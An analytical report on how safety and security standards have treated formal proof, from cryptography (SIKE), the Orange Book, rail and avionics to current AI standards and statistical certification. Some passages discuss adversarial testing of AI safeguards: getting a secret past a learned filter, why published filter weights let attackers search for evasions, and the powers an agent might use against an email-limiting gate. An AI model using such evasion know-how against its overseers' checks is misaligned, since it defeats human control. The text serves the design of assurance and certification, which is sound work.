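A proof checker would not have prevented the failure of SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys that was a candidate in NIST's post-quantum competition. Its security depended on how hard it is to solve SIDH, a 2011 problem about secret maps between elliptic curves. On 5 July 2022, NIST moved SIKE into a fourth round and called it attractive for its small keys.

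Within weeks, Castryck and Decru published a program that recovered the secret key, in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*. On a single processor core, it took about an hour at SIKE's lowest security level and less than 21 hours at its highest. The number of steps in the best general attack grew with the fourth root of a large prime (Castryck and Decru, 2023). At the lowest level, that is more than 10^32 steps.

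Users of SIDH publish the result of their secret map and its effect on certain points. Castryck and Decru used a 1997 theorem by Ernst Kani to turn this extra information into a test for whether a guess at part of the secret is right. At the lowest security level, the secret is a number with 137 digits in base 3. Guessing two digits at a time finds it in about 300 tests, instead of a search through about 10^65 possibilities.

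David Jao, one of SIKE's inventors, confirmed that the attack breaks SIDH itself (The Hacker News, 2022). A reduction from SIKE to SIDH can still be valid, but it no longer gives any assurance that SIKE is secure. The theorem behind the attack is fourteen years older than the SIDH problem, so people had been confident in SIDH partly because nobody had connected the two. NIST's caution worked, since it had asked for more study and had not yet standardised SIKE.

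### The dispute over "provable security"

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes made a general case against relying on such proofs in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004). They argue that theorems and proofs in the style of pure mathematics often have limited relevance to cryptography, and that papers written this way are frequently misleading. Outsiders take "provably secure" as a guarantee, but the theorem only relates one unproved claim to another. Proofs can also be wrong. In 1994 Bellare and Rogaway published a security proof for OAEP, a widely used way of preparing messages for encryption, and in 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof.

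They also complain that a correct reduction can be too loose to give a useful guarantee at the key sizes people use. Suppose solving the hard problem takes 2^128 steps, but the reduction turns an attack into a solution that takes 2^60 times as long as the attack. The theorem then guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2^68 steps. A million processors that each perform a billion steps a second could do that many in under four days.

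Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes's "Another Look at 'Provable Security'" was fundamentally flawed in its philosophy and reflected a misunderstanding of theoretical research in cryptography. Mihir Bellare had already given a more practical defence of security proofs in 1998. He argued that if a protocol has a reduction to a cipher, any attack on the protocol is also an attack on the cipher, so analysts can concentrate on a few ciphers instead of attacking every protocol that uses them.

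Bellare's argument is good when the reduction is correct and reasonably tight. But OCB2 is the kind of scheme he advises analysts not to attack directly. Koblitz and Menezes are right that proofs can lead people to look less carefully, but this is a reason to check proofs better and keep attacking schemes, not to abandon proofs. NIST roughly follows this approach, counting a proof in a scheme's favour while still inviting anyone to try to break the scheme.

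### How far the comparison with AI holds

This approach worked in cryptography because specifications are short, people agree on what counts as an attack, the algorithms are small and don't change, and rivals compete in the open.

| | Permission gate | Learned filter | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short specification | Yes, for rules about actions | Not for harm | Not for most behaviour that matters |
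| Agreed definition of an attack | Yes, once the attacker's powers are fixed | Only for narrow cases | Only for narrow cases |
| Small, fixed algorithm | Yes | No | No |
| Open competition | Practical | Helps attackers | Limited to models with public weights |

The email gate is the closest match. A run that releases a fourth unapproved email within sixty minutes is a break, regardless of what the emails contain. People would have to agree on the attacker's powers, such as whether the agent can change the clock, run its own scripts or crash the machine at a chosen moment. A standard could list these powers and apply the same list to every vendor's gate, much as NIST did with decryption requests.

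A standards body could also run an open competition for gates. Companies could share the program that enforces rules, but they use different tools and need different rules, so they would still have to review their own policies. One advantage of a gate's proof over a cryptographic reduction is that it needs no unproved claim that a problem is hard, unless the gate uses digital signatures to check approvals. The proof is more likely to fail in the way OCB2 did, when a deployment doesn't meet one of the theorem's conditions.

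People will often disagree about whether a message that got past a learned filter was harmful. Organisers of a public contest could avoid this by putting a random password in an agent's files and inviting people to get it past the filter, since nobody could dispute a success. But publishing the filter for such a contest is riskier than publishing a cipher. NIST could publish AES because the cipher's security depends on a key, which each user chooses and can change. A filter has no key, so anyone with a copy of its weights can try millions of disguised messages in private and keep the ones that work. Vendors therefore have a reason to keep filters secret, which shuts out many of the people whose failed attacks would give a certifier confidence.

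Language models have the same problems, and they also change too quickly for this kind of testing. The AES candidates faced public attack for 21 months, Rainbow lasted about four years in NIST's competition, and SIDH lasted eleven years before anyone broke it. AI companies often replace a model within months, and much of the evidence from attacks on the old model may not apply to the new one. A standard for language models would also need a more lenient pass mark. NIST dropped Rainbow after one sufficiently good attack, and a standard that strict would probably approve no language models.

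## What happened when safety and security standards asked for proof

Standards for trains, aircraft and military computers have required proof, rewarded it with a higher rating, or accepted it in place of tests. According to premise 5, this should have led companies to build better mechanisms. In most cases they built very few provable systems, although some were very good.

### The A1 class of the Orange Book

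Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted computers that could hold both secret and unclassified files and serve people with different clearances. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) recounts that teams of testers got around the controls on existing systems whenever they tried. In 1983 the Department of Defense published the Orange Book, named after its cover, which set criteria for rating the security of commercial systems. The ratings rose from D, for minimal protection, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1.

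The usual model of security came from David Bell and Leonard LaPadula. If unclassified is level 0 and top secret is level 3, a program at level *p* may read a file at level *f* only if *f* ≤ *p*, and write to it only if *f* ≥ *p*. The second rule stops a program with secret clearance from copying what it reads into an unclassified file, even if an attacker has tampered with the program.

For an A1 rating, a vendor had to specify its design formally and use an approved proof tool to show that the design agreed with a security model, but it didn't have to prove anything about the code. Robert Boyer and J Moore, two specialists in automated proof, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI defended it, arguing that proofs about code are irrelevant if the specification is wrong, and that a vendor will be several versions ahead by the time anyone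 has proved everything.

*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) counts 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, only four of them at A1. The first A1 product, Honeywell's SCOMP, sold fewer than thirty copies and never broke even. When Honeywell considered a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3, so the company did no more formal work.

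The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) spent most of the 1980s on a secure kernel for its VAX computers. By late 1989 customers were testing it, and its developers were confident it could earn an A1 rating, although they never finished the formal specification. Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled it in 1990 because he expected too few sales. The kernel let many people share one computer, but customers were moving to workstations. It also lacked Ethernet support and ran on ageing hardware, and export controls would probably have blocked many sales, even to close NATO allies.

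The best cost records come from LOCK, a secure system that Honeywell and its spin-off Secure Computing built for the US government. *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) reports that formal specification and proof added about 58% to the cost of the security-critical software. This work found 68% of the security flaws detected in LOCK's critical security mechanisms. But in LOCK's successor, a gateway for military email, only 14% of all detected flaws were of a kind that formal methods could find. The proofs covered secrecy, and the developers had no formal specification of performance or availability.

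The A1 requirements did affect LOCK's design. The developers separated the security software from the version of Unix that people used, and ran fewer than 1,000 lines of C in the processor's most privileged mode, to limit how much they had to analyse. LOCK still ran at about 97% of the speed of an ordinary system. It never completed an A1 evaluation, because Secure Computing couldn't afford what it might cost. Military customers instead approved the email gateway using LOCK's proofs and other documents, along with extensive testing.

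### Defence Standard 00-55

In April 1991 the UK Ministry of Defence issued Interim Defence Standard 00-55 for safety-critical software in military equipment. *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55* (Bradley, 1993) notes that the standard made formal methods mandatory across a large and influential industrial sector. A 1989 draft had been controversial, according to *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* (Tierney, 1991). Before its release, a minister told Parliament that consultation would settle how far formal methods would be mandatory (Hansard, 1989).

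SHOLIS, which tells a ship's crew whether a helicopter can safely take off or land, was the first system whose developers tried to meet every requirement of the standard. Praxis built it in 1996 and 1997, about five years after the standard appeared, according to *Industrial Experience with SPARK* by Chapman, who worked for the company. The engineers wrote the specification in a mathematical notation called Z and the program in SPARK, a restricted version of the Ada programming language that is easier to analyse. They proved that the whole program was free of errors such as division by zero, and that its safety-critical parts met their specification. This took about 9,000 proofs, and a tool found roughly three quarters of them automatically.

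According to the project's records, proofs about the Z specification found about 16% of the faults using 2.5% of the total effort, while unit testing, which checks small pieces of a program separately, found about the same share using 25%. *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects* (Ladkin, 2016) reproduces a ranking of the phases by faults found per unit of effort, with specification proof first, code proof in the middle, and unit testing last.

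Proof of the specification came early, when there were more faults to find, and this affects the comparison. The methods also caught different faults. Unit tests exposed errors in fixed-point arithmetic, which the proof tools couldn't model precisely. Code proof found a path through the program that violated a safety rule, and a developer then reproduced the problem by pressing a few buttons.

The ministry later gave contractors more freedom. The 1997 issue of the standard still called for formal specification and design, but in 2004 a revision of another standard, 00-56, replaced it. Escher Technologies, a company that sells verification tools, says that analysis was still meant to provide the main argument for safety under this revision, but that the revision gave no detailed guidance on how to build that argument for software. Contractors often turned to civilian standards instead. The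 ministry issued a new 00-55 in 2014, covering the safety of programmable parts of defence systems.

### The dispute over VIPER

While the ministry was preparing 00-55, its research laboratory, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), was promoting a microprocessor called VIPER as mathematically proved. RSRE designed the chip for uses such as aircraft and reactor control, where an error could kill people.

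RSRE described VIPER at several levels, from the effect of each instruction down to the individual logic gates. Avra Cohn at Cambridge used a proof checker to prove that the second level agreed with the top one, and partly proved that the third, a diagram of the chip's main blocks, agreed with the second. RSRE checked the gates by what it called "intelligent exhaustion", in which it simulated selected cases and argued that they covered all the others.

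NASA commissioned an outside review, *Report on the formal specification and partial verification of the VIPER microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991), which found insufficient evidence that anyone had proved the gate-level design. A retrospective from the time, *VIPER project*, described the proof of the implementation as partial and still in progress, and said most of the problems arose where different notations met, such as between the English description and the formal specification.

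In 1991 Charter Technologies, which had licensed VIPER, sued the ministry, claiming among other things that the ministry had misrepresented the proof. The ministry contested the claim, and Charter went out of business before the case reached trial. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who tells the story in his 2001 book *Mechanizing Proof*, had predicted with colleagues in 1987 that a court would eventually have to decide what counts as a proof of a computer system.

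MacKenzie presents the dispute as one between two traditions. Critics of the claim that VIPER had been proved wanted a chain of formal deductions from the specification to the gates. Some engineers replied that this definition of proof was too strict, because most published mathematics would also fail it. Both meanings are reasonable, but a buyer could not tell which one the seller meant by "proved". A standard that rewards proof has to define it, because sellers benefit from a loose meaning.

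### Higher ratings under the Common Criteria

European governments thought the Orange Book had combined two separate things. To earn a higher rating, a product needed both more security features and stronger evidence that they worked. Simple products with very strong evidence therefore could not earn high ratings. The rule also made proof harder, because A1 systems were large (the VAX kernel had almost 50,000 statements).

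The Common Criteria, an international scheme that replaced the Orange Book in the late 1990s, largely separates a product's security features from the evidence that they work. It grades that evidence from EAL1 to EAL7 and requires formal methods only near the top.

| Level | What the evidence must include |
|---|---|
| EAL5 | A design in a structured notation, without proof |
| EAL6 | A formal model of the security policy, with a proof that the modelled product can't reach an insecure state |
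| EAL7 | A formal specification and a formal top-level design, with a proof that they agree |

Even EAL7 requires no proof about source code, so the proof of seL4's C code goes further than the highest level asks.

The scheme has issued thousands of certificates, but only a handful at EAL7. Several of those went to data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. This supports the European argument, since a data diode is useful but has very little that needs proving. Makers of smart-card chips regularly reach EAL6, probably because banks and governments demand high ratings for payment cards and passports. Makers of most other products have little incentive to seek such ratings. Countries originally agreed to recognise each other's certificates only up to EAL4, and in 2014 they lowered the usual limit to EAL2.

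An evaluation can also cost more than a proof. The Ganssle Group, in a column on embedded software, estimates that fully proving an operating system kernel costs about $700 per line of code. For an EAL6 evaluation, it cites about $1,000 per line at one company and an estimate of $10,000 per line from the research group behind the proof. These figures are second-hand and rough, but they suggest that much of the expense comes from documents and inspections.

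High ratings haven't prevented serious flaws. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the security firm NinjaLab extracted secret keys from Infineon security chips by measuring their electromagnetic emissions during a calculation. How long the calculation took depended on a secret. Evaluators had missed the flaw for about fourteen years, through some eighty high-level evaluations. A formal model of which users may read which data doesn't cover how long a calculation takes. Lipner reports that ordinary commercial products evaluated at lower levels fared no better under attack than unevaluated ones. The participating governments eventually moved from examining designs in detail towards narrow tests of specific features.

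### Railways and the B method

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, assigns safety functions a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function that operates continuously, SIL 4 means less than one dangerous failure per hundred million hours. The standard recommends formal methods at SIL 2 and 3 and "highly recommends" them at SIL 4. EN 50128, the European standard for railway software until 2023, highly recommended them at SIL 3 and 4. Developers could still comply without proof by using another approved combination of techniques.

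The best-known railway example is the software that controls the driverless trains on line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998. Matra Transport developed the safety-critical part of the software with the B method. In this method, engineers start from a short formal specification and turn it into a program in stages, proving that each stage agrees with the one before.

Suppose the specification includes the rule that no two trains may occupy the same section of track, and represents the occupied sections as a set. The engineers first prove that every operation preserves this rule, just as the company did for the email gate. A later version replaces the set with a list of true and false values, one for each section. The engineers must then prove that a value is true exactly when its section belongs to the original set, and that every operation keeps it that way. After more stages like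 this, the description is close enough to a program for a tool to translate it into Ada.

Matra used the B method to produce about 86,000 lines of Ada for a metro line. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who created B, later reported that the project required 27,800 proofs. A tool found about 92% of them, and people spent roughly seven months of work on the rest. The engineers skipped unit testing for the proved software, and according to Abrial, nobody found a bug in it in later tests or in service. Railway suppliers have since used B on other metro lines.

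EN 50128 had little influence on line 14, because its first full edition appeared three years after the line opened. The main influence was RATP, the Paris transport operator. In the 1980s, RATP had sought proofs for the speed-control software on a busy suburban line after testing failed to convince it that the software was safe. Line 14's trains run their software on specially designed processors that detect their own hardware errors, so their safety record doesn't depend on the proofs alone.

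Chapman describes a SIL 4 project that left verification too late. The team chose SPARK to satisfy its regulator but generated ordinary Ada code from diagrams, planning to convert it after testing. The generated code kept all the program's data in one shared pool and broke several of SPARK's rules. The conversion required late changes, the integrated system failed to meet its requirements, and the customer had to reconsider what the system was supposed to do. A company that treats a preference for proof as paperwork to complete at the end of a project takes on the extra work but gets few of the benefits.

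### Proof in place of tests in aviation

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, dates from 2011. Software whose failure could cause a crash must meet its strictest level, Level A, which requires a demanding form of test coverage called MC/DC. Suppose a program deploys the thrust reversers if the aircraft is on the ground and either its wheels are turning or the pilot has pressed an override. The tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself, which takes at least four tests. A large program contains thousands of such decisions.

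The DO-333 supplement lets developers replace some of this testing with proof. They must show that the proof method is sound and that the formal model faithfully represents the software. If they drop the tests used to measure coverage, they must also show in other ways that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no unintended code. They still have to run tests on the real hardware.

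Before DO-333 existed, Airbus replaced unit tests with proofs for part of the Level A software on the A380. Its engineers specified what each C function required and had to produce, then used a tool called Caveat to prove that the function met the specification. Later tests on the aircraft's computers covered the proofs' assumptions about the compiler and hardware. The published examples come mostly from a few large companies, such as Airbus and Dassault, that can afford specialists and reuse their methods on many aircraft.

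Analysis that stops short of proof can also save money without replacing tests. Lockheed wrote about 80% of the core software for the C-130J transport aircraft's mission computer in SPARK. Before testing, it checked how data flowed through the software but did no proofs. Chapman says Lockheed saved 80% of its expected budget for MC/DC testing, but also credits the company's mature processes and formal requirements. In one case, engineers had spent about 30 person-days on a test rig without finding an error that the SPARK tool located in about an hour.

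### Why so few companies chose proof

Immature tools are part of the explanation. In the early 1980s, specialists could verify perhaps two to six lines of code a day, and there were probably fewer than 200 of them in the world. DARPA (2025) likewise says that complexity had until recently kept verified software from wide use in the defence industry. But while better tools would have lowered costs for DEC and Honeywell, they would not have brought in customers. DEC had already paid for most of the work on its kernel when it cancelled the project, and Honeywell had an A1 product on sale.

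Slow evaluation made A1-rated products less attractive. The network security system Blacker received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation. By the time such a product reached the market, government buyers often chose cheaper, less secure products with newer features. Developers told MacKenzie and Pottinger that agencies would ask for strong security and then waive the requirement.

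Weak demand explains more of the record. In 1987 the US government required agencies that handled national security information to use systems rated C2. Companies had completed 12 evaluations at that level by 1990 and 32 by 1998. The comparison is imperfect because C2 was much easier to reach than A1 and involved no proof, but it shows that vendors responded when buyers had to insist on a rating. Governments have limited power to create enough demand on their own. *NetTop 8 Years Later*, an account of a US National Security Agency project, says that the government market was far too small to influence successful commercial vendors.

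Demand was weak partly because of the criterion itself. Banks cared more about preventing unauthorised changes to data than about military secrecy levels. Even the military found an email system based on the Bell–LaPadula model almost unusable.

The model also had a logical weakness. In 1985 John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory described "System Z", which responds to any request by moving every user and file to the lowest security level. Everyone can then read everything, but no state breaks the rules about reading and writing, because every user and file is at the same level. A proof by induction like the one for the email gate would therefore succeed. The specification lacked a rule about who may change the levels. MacKenzie and Pottinger note that people dispute whether System Z refutes the model.

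Line 14 had neither problem, because RATP was paying for the software and cared directly about the property that Matra proved. If this explanation is right, cheaper proofs will increase uptake mainly where someone already wants the proved property and has the power to insist on it.

There is much less evidence on whether proof makes systems safer. Provable systems were usually simpler than their competitors and had more money and more experienced engineers, and the A1 products sold too few copies to give a useful failure rate. *The Use of Formal Methods* makes a similar point about safety standards in general, that nobody has reliably shown that following a particular process makes software better. Comparisons within a single project avoid some of these problems, because the same team worked on the same system. LOCK and SHOLIS are the best evidence of this kind. In both, formal methods found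 a large share of the faults in the properties that people had specified, but testing was still necessary for the rest.

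## What current AI standards say about formal verification

As of late 2026, no major AI standard or law requires formal proof. Some recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. Most of the others let developers submit a proof but don't say how much weight it would be given.

### A standard for proving robustness

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), usually known by its number, 24029-2, explains how to use formal methods to prove that a neural network is robust. A developer describes the network mathematically, writes down a requirement and runs a tool, which returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. The requirement can use any of four criteria:

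- Stability is whether the output stays the same when the input changes. For example, a picture of a car should still get the label "car" after a rotation of up to five degrees.
- Sensitivity is how much the output changes. This suits networks that estimate a number, such as a temperature.
- Relevance is which inputs affect the output most. A network that identifies vehicles should perhaps rely on the wheels and not on the road behind them.
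- Reachability is where a system can end up when the network controls it over many steps. For an aircraft, the states to avoid would be collisions.

Relevance is an odd criterion for a standard about proof, because the standard allows two networks to have very different relevance results and both be acceptable. It also suggests that experts could vote to settle disagreements. Reachability is the closest of the four criteria to what people usually mean by safety. It requires a world model, as does the proof that two aircraft stay five miles apart.

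The standard covers ReLU and similar networks, networks with mostly binary parameters, recurrent networks (which process a sequence while keeping an internal memory) and transformers. It says that formal methods apply to all types of network but have problems with scale, and that attention layers are the hardest part of a transformer to verify. For a large language model, the most likely result of verification by far is "no conclusion".

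The standard requires developers to state the range of inputs, the property and the expected outputs, but it doesn't set a minimum for any of them. One carmaker could prove that its labels stay the same under a 10% change in brightness, another could prove this only for a 1% change, and both would have followed the standard. The range of inputs can also be hard to define formally. One of the standard's examples is a face-detection system for faces that measure at least 40 by 40 pixels and are more than 70% visible. Checking the second condition requires a definition of a face, and the lack of a similar definition prevents a carmaker from specifying "pedestrian".

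### Guidance for testers, carmakers and factories

ISO/IEC 42119-3, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a companion draft on testing, allows organisations to use formal methods, simulation, statistical evaluation or any combination of the three. The final draft went to a vote in the summer of 2025, and in October ISO referred it back to the committee.

The draft gives two conflicting definitions of soundness. One requires a process to correctly identify all valid behaviours of a system, and the other requires that whatever the process reports as true is true. A verifier that returns "not proved" for everything meets only the second. A certifier needs the second definition because it is the one that rules out false assurance.

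Some of the draft's practical advice could also mislead a certifier. If a solver can't decide whether a property holds, the draft suggests strengthening the condition on the inputs or outputs until it can. Suppose the solver can't decide whether a label survives a 10% change in brightness. Restricting the change to 2% may quickly produce a proof, but one that covers far fewer images. Requiring the right label to win by a wide margin may instead produce a counterexample in which it wins narrowly, which doesn't violate the original property. A certifier should therefore compare the property the developer proved with the one the developer first set out to prove.

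Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, say that ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, also recommends formal methods for high-risk systems. They describe a process that ISO/PAS 8800 shares with 24029-2, in which a safety engineer states the requirement, a control engineer makes it concrete, and a specialist in formal methods translates it into logic. The three usually have to repeat this several times, partly because they use different technical languages.

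CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has to draw on such documents because IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industry, doesn't cover neural networks in safety systems. A plant could still use a network for everyday control and a conventional circuit for emergency shutdown, as in the Simplex architecture.

One CERN project used a neural network to control the fans in a cooling tower, and researchers wanted to know whether the network could ever set a speed in a particular range. Verifiers prove statements about every input, so the researchers asked whether every input gives a speed outside the range. A counterexample is an input that gives a speed in the range, which shows that the network can set one.

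A rule about a single decision by a network is easier to verify than a rule such as "the temperature never goes above 60°C", because in the second case each decision feeds back into the next reading. Fink and colleagues report that the best tools have proved properties of networks with tens of thousands of ReLU units when feedback is ignored, but that most of the general methods for systems with feedback don't scale to large networks.

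### Aviation

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is now moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation. The latest draft of EASA's machine learning guidance adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic.

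In ForMuLA, a 2023 study with the avionics company Collins Aerospace, EASA applied formal methods to a network that predicts how much longer a bearing will last. One suitable property for such a network is that the predicted life should never go up when the signs of wear get worse. This specification is compact, and it is more informative than local robustness because it describes something a correct prediction must do.

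The main technical standard, ED-324 (ARP6983 in the US), is still unfinished. European and American standards bodies have been working on it together since 2019. In August 2025, SAE International & EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026, but the target date on the committee's page (EUROCAE, *WG-114*) is now 31 December 2026.

*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre et al., 2025) notes that neither EASA's guidance nor the draft of ED-324 prescribes particular methods, so a developer can use proof or another method. Both documents cover only functions whose failure would have "minor" or "major" consequences, the two least serious categories. They therefore exclude software whose failure could cause a crash, the kind for which Airbus found it worthwhile to replace unit tests with proofs.

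Under ED-324, engineers first train and check a network, then build the version that will run on the aircraft and show that it keeps the properties they checked. Valot and colleagues propose a way to show this without repeating every check. Suppose a network estimates the distance to a runway and must be accurate to within 5 metres on the test images. If the trained network's largest error is 4.2 metres, the aircraft's version will still meet the requirement if its estimates differ from the trained network's by no more than 0.8 metres on any test image.

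This argument is a small proof, but it covers only the test images. If the developers had proved a limit for every possible image, they would also need to show that the two versions stay close on every image, and comparing them on a test set wouldn't be enough.

### Why a proof needs an exact description of the network

Developers usually move a trained network between programs in the ONNX file format. Verifiers typically read the network from an ONNX file and the property from a separate file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), which updates the format for properties, explains that this separation lets people verify the same file they deploy. But the property's meaning then depends on the meaning of the ONNX file, and ONNX has no formal semantics (an exact mathematical definition of what each operation does).

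Suppose a network stores numbers as 8-bit integers, which run from −128 to 127, and has to add 1 to 127. One chip might return 127, the closest number it can store, while another might wrap round to −128. If a car brakes whenever the result is above 100, a verifier that assumes the first behaviour can prove that the car brakes, but a car with the second chip would not brake.

The meaning of an ONNX operation also depends on which version of the operator list the file uses. *TorchLean* (2026) reduces the risk of confusion by having Lean check bounds on a network's output against a single shared definition of each operation. But a Python program must first translate the ONNX file into a form Lean can read, and users have to trust that translation.

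Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of precision for describing a network. The first is ordinary mathematics on exact numbers. The second specifies the number format and what happens when a number doesn't fit. The third fixes the order of every operation, since rounding can make the result depend on that order. The fourth also specifies how the hardware carries out each operation, so that two versions of the network agree exactly. Each successive level makes the developers' job harder but leaves less room for the aircraft's version to behave differently.

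SONNX (Safe ONNX), a working group whose members include Airbus, Thales and several research institutes, is trying to supply the missing definitions. *Dependable AI*, by fellow member Critical Software, describes two papers accepted in 2026. The first defines operations both mathematically and as a more detailed implementation, and proves that the implementation agrees with the mathematics. The second does the same for the way a network combines its operations. The group plans to provide a verified reference program for testing faster versions. This testing would catch many differences, but it would not prove that the fast version running on the aircraft always matches the reference.

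### The EU AI Act and general-purpose models

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) notes that neither this article nor Article 9, on risk management, specifies what form evidence of compliance must take. Under Article 15, developers may achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans, which are among the easiest mechanisms to verify formally.

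Much will depend on the harmonised standards that European committees are writing, because a developer that follows one is presumed to comply with the part of the EU AI Act that the standard covers. The committee responsible, CEN/CLC/JTC 21, also helped prepare ISO/IEC 24029-2, so it already has a text on formal methods it could cite.

Levy and Perl also cite legal scholars who complain that companies mostly certify their own compliance. If the scholars are right, the Act gives developers little reason to produce proofs, because a company that assesses itself doesn't have to convince a sceptic.

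Rules for general-purpose models focus on testing. The EU's 2025 code of practice, which developers can sign voluntarily, calls for evaluations such as benchmarks, attacks by testers and studies of how much a model helps people do harm. Its optional safety measures include techniques that give high-assurance quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour. These are close to what Dalrymple and colleagues want, but nobody can yet supply such a guarantee for a frontier model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and use outside assessors, but lets them choose the evidence.

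Laboratories have also begun to write safety cases, or documents much like them. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A proof can support some steps and tests can support others. For the email agent, the induction would support the claim that the gate enforces the limit. Rerunning the proof would show that it still does so in the current release, and a team of attackers could test whether any email can bypass the gate.

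AI laboratories' safety arguments have so far mostly been about the models themselves, where formal proof is of little use. For example, Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on its models' sabotage risk relied on tests of the models' behaviour and abilities, and on monitoring and security measures.

| Standard or law | Status in late 2026 | How it treats proof |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published | Explains how to produce one, without requiring it |
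| ISO/IEC 42119-3 | Draft referred back to committee in October 2025 | Accepts it alongside simulation and evaluation |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published | Recommends formal methods for high-risk systems |
| IEC 61511 | Published | Has no provision for neural networks |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Accepts it, for less critical functions only |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, with high-risk duties starting in December 2027 | Doesn't specify the form of evidence |
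| EU code of practice | Published, voluntary | Lists quantitative guarantees as one option |

None of these offers a higher rating or a lighter inspection in return for a proof.

### Setting an acceptable failure rate and sampling for it

Levy and Perl propose statistical certification as a way to fill the gap in the AI Act. First, an authority publicly decides how often a system may fail, and under what range of conditions. They compare this to a speed limit, which society accepts even though some drivers who obey it will still crash. The developer then estimates the failure rate using a sampling method called RoMA, which works as follows for an image classifier:

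1. Take one image and make many randomly altered copies, with no change larger than the agreed limit.
2. Run the network on each copy and record the highest score it gives to any wrong label.
3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, apply a standard transformation and test again.
4. Use the curve to calculate how often a wrong label would score above a set threshold.

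An extension called gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of images in one category, such as pedestrians, averages the results, and adds a margin for sampling error.

RoMA doesn't need access to the network's internals, so it works on models of any size and on models whose weights are secret. Researchers compared it with an exact method on collision-avoidance networks of about 300 units, and its estimates were within 1% of the true probabilities. RoMA took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

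That accuracy is good enough for estimating a failure rate of a few per cent, but not much help with very rare failures. Suppose the wrong labels' scores average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a failure means a score above 0.5. That is eight standard deviations above the average, so the bell curve gives a probability of about 6 in 10^16. A thousand copies would be enough to fit the curve, but without the curve, a thousand trials without a failure would support an upper bound of only 0.3%, by the rule of three. The far smaller figure depends on assuming that the bell curve is accurate far beyond any score in the sample. If one altered copy in a million triggers different behaviour in the network, a sample of a thousand will miss it 99.9% of the time.

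Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. They also say that language models often fail the bell-curve test when the alterations are typing errors. In one experiment the estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the true value, but there is no formal guarantee without the bell curve.

Another problem is the margin that gRoMA adds, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For *n* images and 99% confidence, the margin is √(ln 100 / (2*n*)), so a margin of 1% takes about 23,000 images. Levy and Perl's example is an automatic braking system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion per hour. They describe the procedure but report no measurements. Getting the margin down to one in a billion would take about 2 × 10^18 images, even if the network never failed. A better inequality would greatly reduce that number, but even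 a simple count of failures would need about five billion trials without a failure for the same confidence.

The units also differ, since the target is a rate per hour and RoMA estimates a probability per altered image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. If every misread image counted as a failure, one failure per billion images would mean about one every 10,000 hours. A braking system can usually recover from one misread image, so the real rate of dangerous failures might be much lower, but somebody would have to show this.

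A RoMA certificate and a proof of local robustness answer similar questions under different assumptions:

| | Proof of local robustness | RoMA certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Every altered copy within the limit | Randomly altered copies |
| Attackers | Covered, within the limit | Excluded by design |
| Access needed | The network's weights | Only the ability to run the network |
| Size of network | Up to tens of thousands of units | Any size |
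| Main assumption | The verifier's model matches the running network | The scores follow a bell curve and the samples resemble real use |

Neither shows that the network classified the original images correctly. gRoMA tests only images that the network already classifies correctly, so if a braking system misses 2% of pedestrians in clear images, those misses don't affect the result.

The first stage of the proposal doesn't depend on RoMA. An authority could publish the conditions and the acceptable failure rate, then accept a proof from developers who can supply one and, from the rest, a bound on the failure rate estimated by sampling. This would supply the pass mark that 24029-2 lacks, because every developer would have to show the same property over the same range of inputs. But according to Levy and Perl, no major jurisdiction has yet decided what failure rate is acceptable for high-risk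 AI.

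## Ways of scoring verifiability

A standard that prefers provable designs needs a way to compare how provable designs are. In "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", Dalrymple and colleagues rate world models from 0 to 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10. A higher level means the approach would give more safety if someone made it work.

### The guaranteed-safe-AI levels

| Level | World model |
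|---|---|
| 0 | No explicit model |
| 1 | A learned simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A learned system that proposes causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models scientists have already made |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | No model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |

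Level 3 matters most to a certifier because it is the first level at which people have inspected everything the proof assumes about the world. ARIA's 2024 programme thesis similarly says that teams of humans must audit the models, so the modelling language has to suit both people and formal tools.

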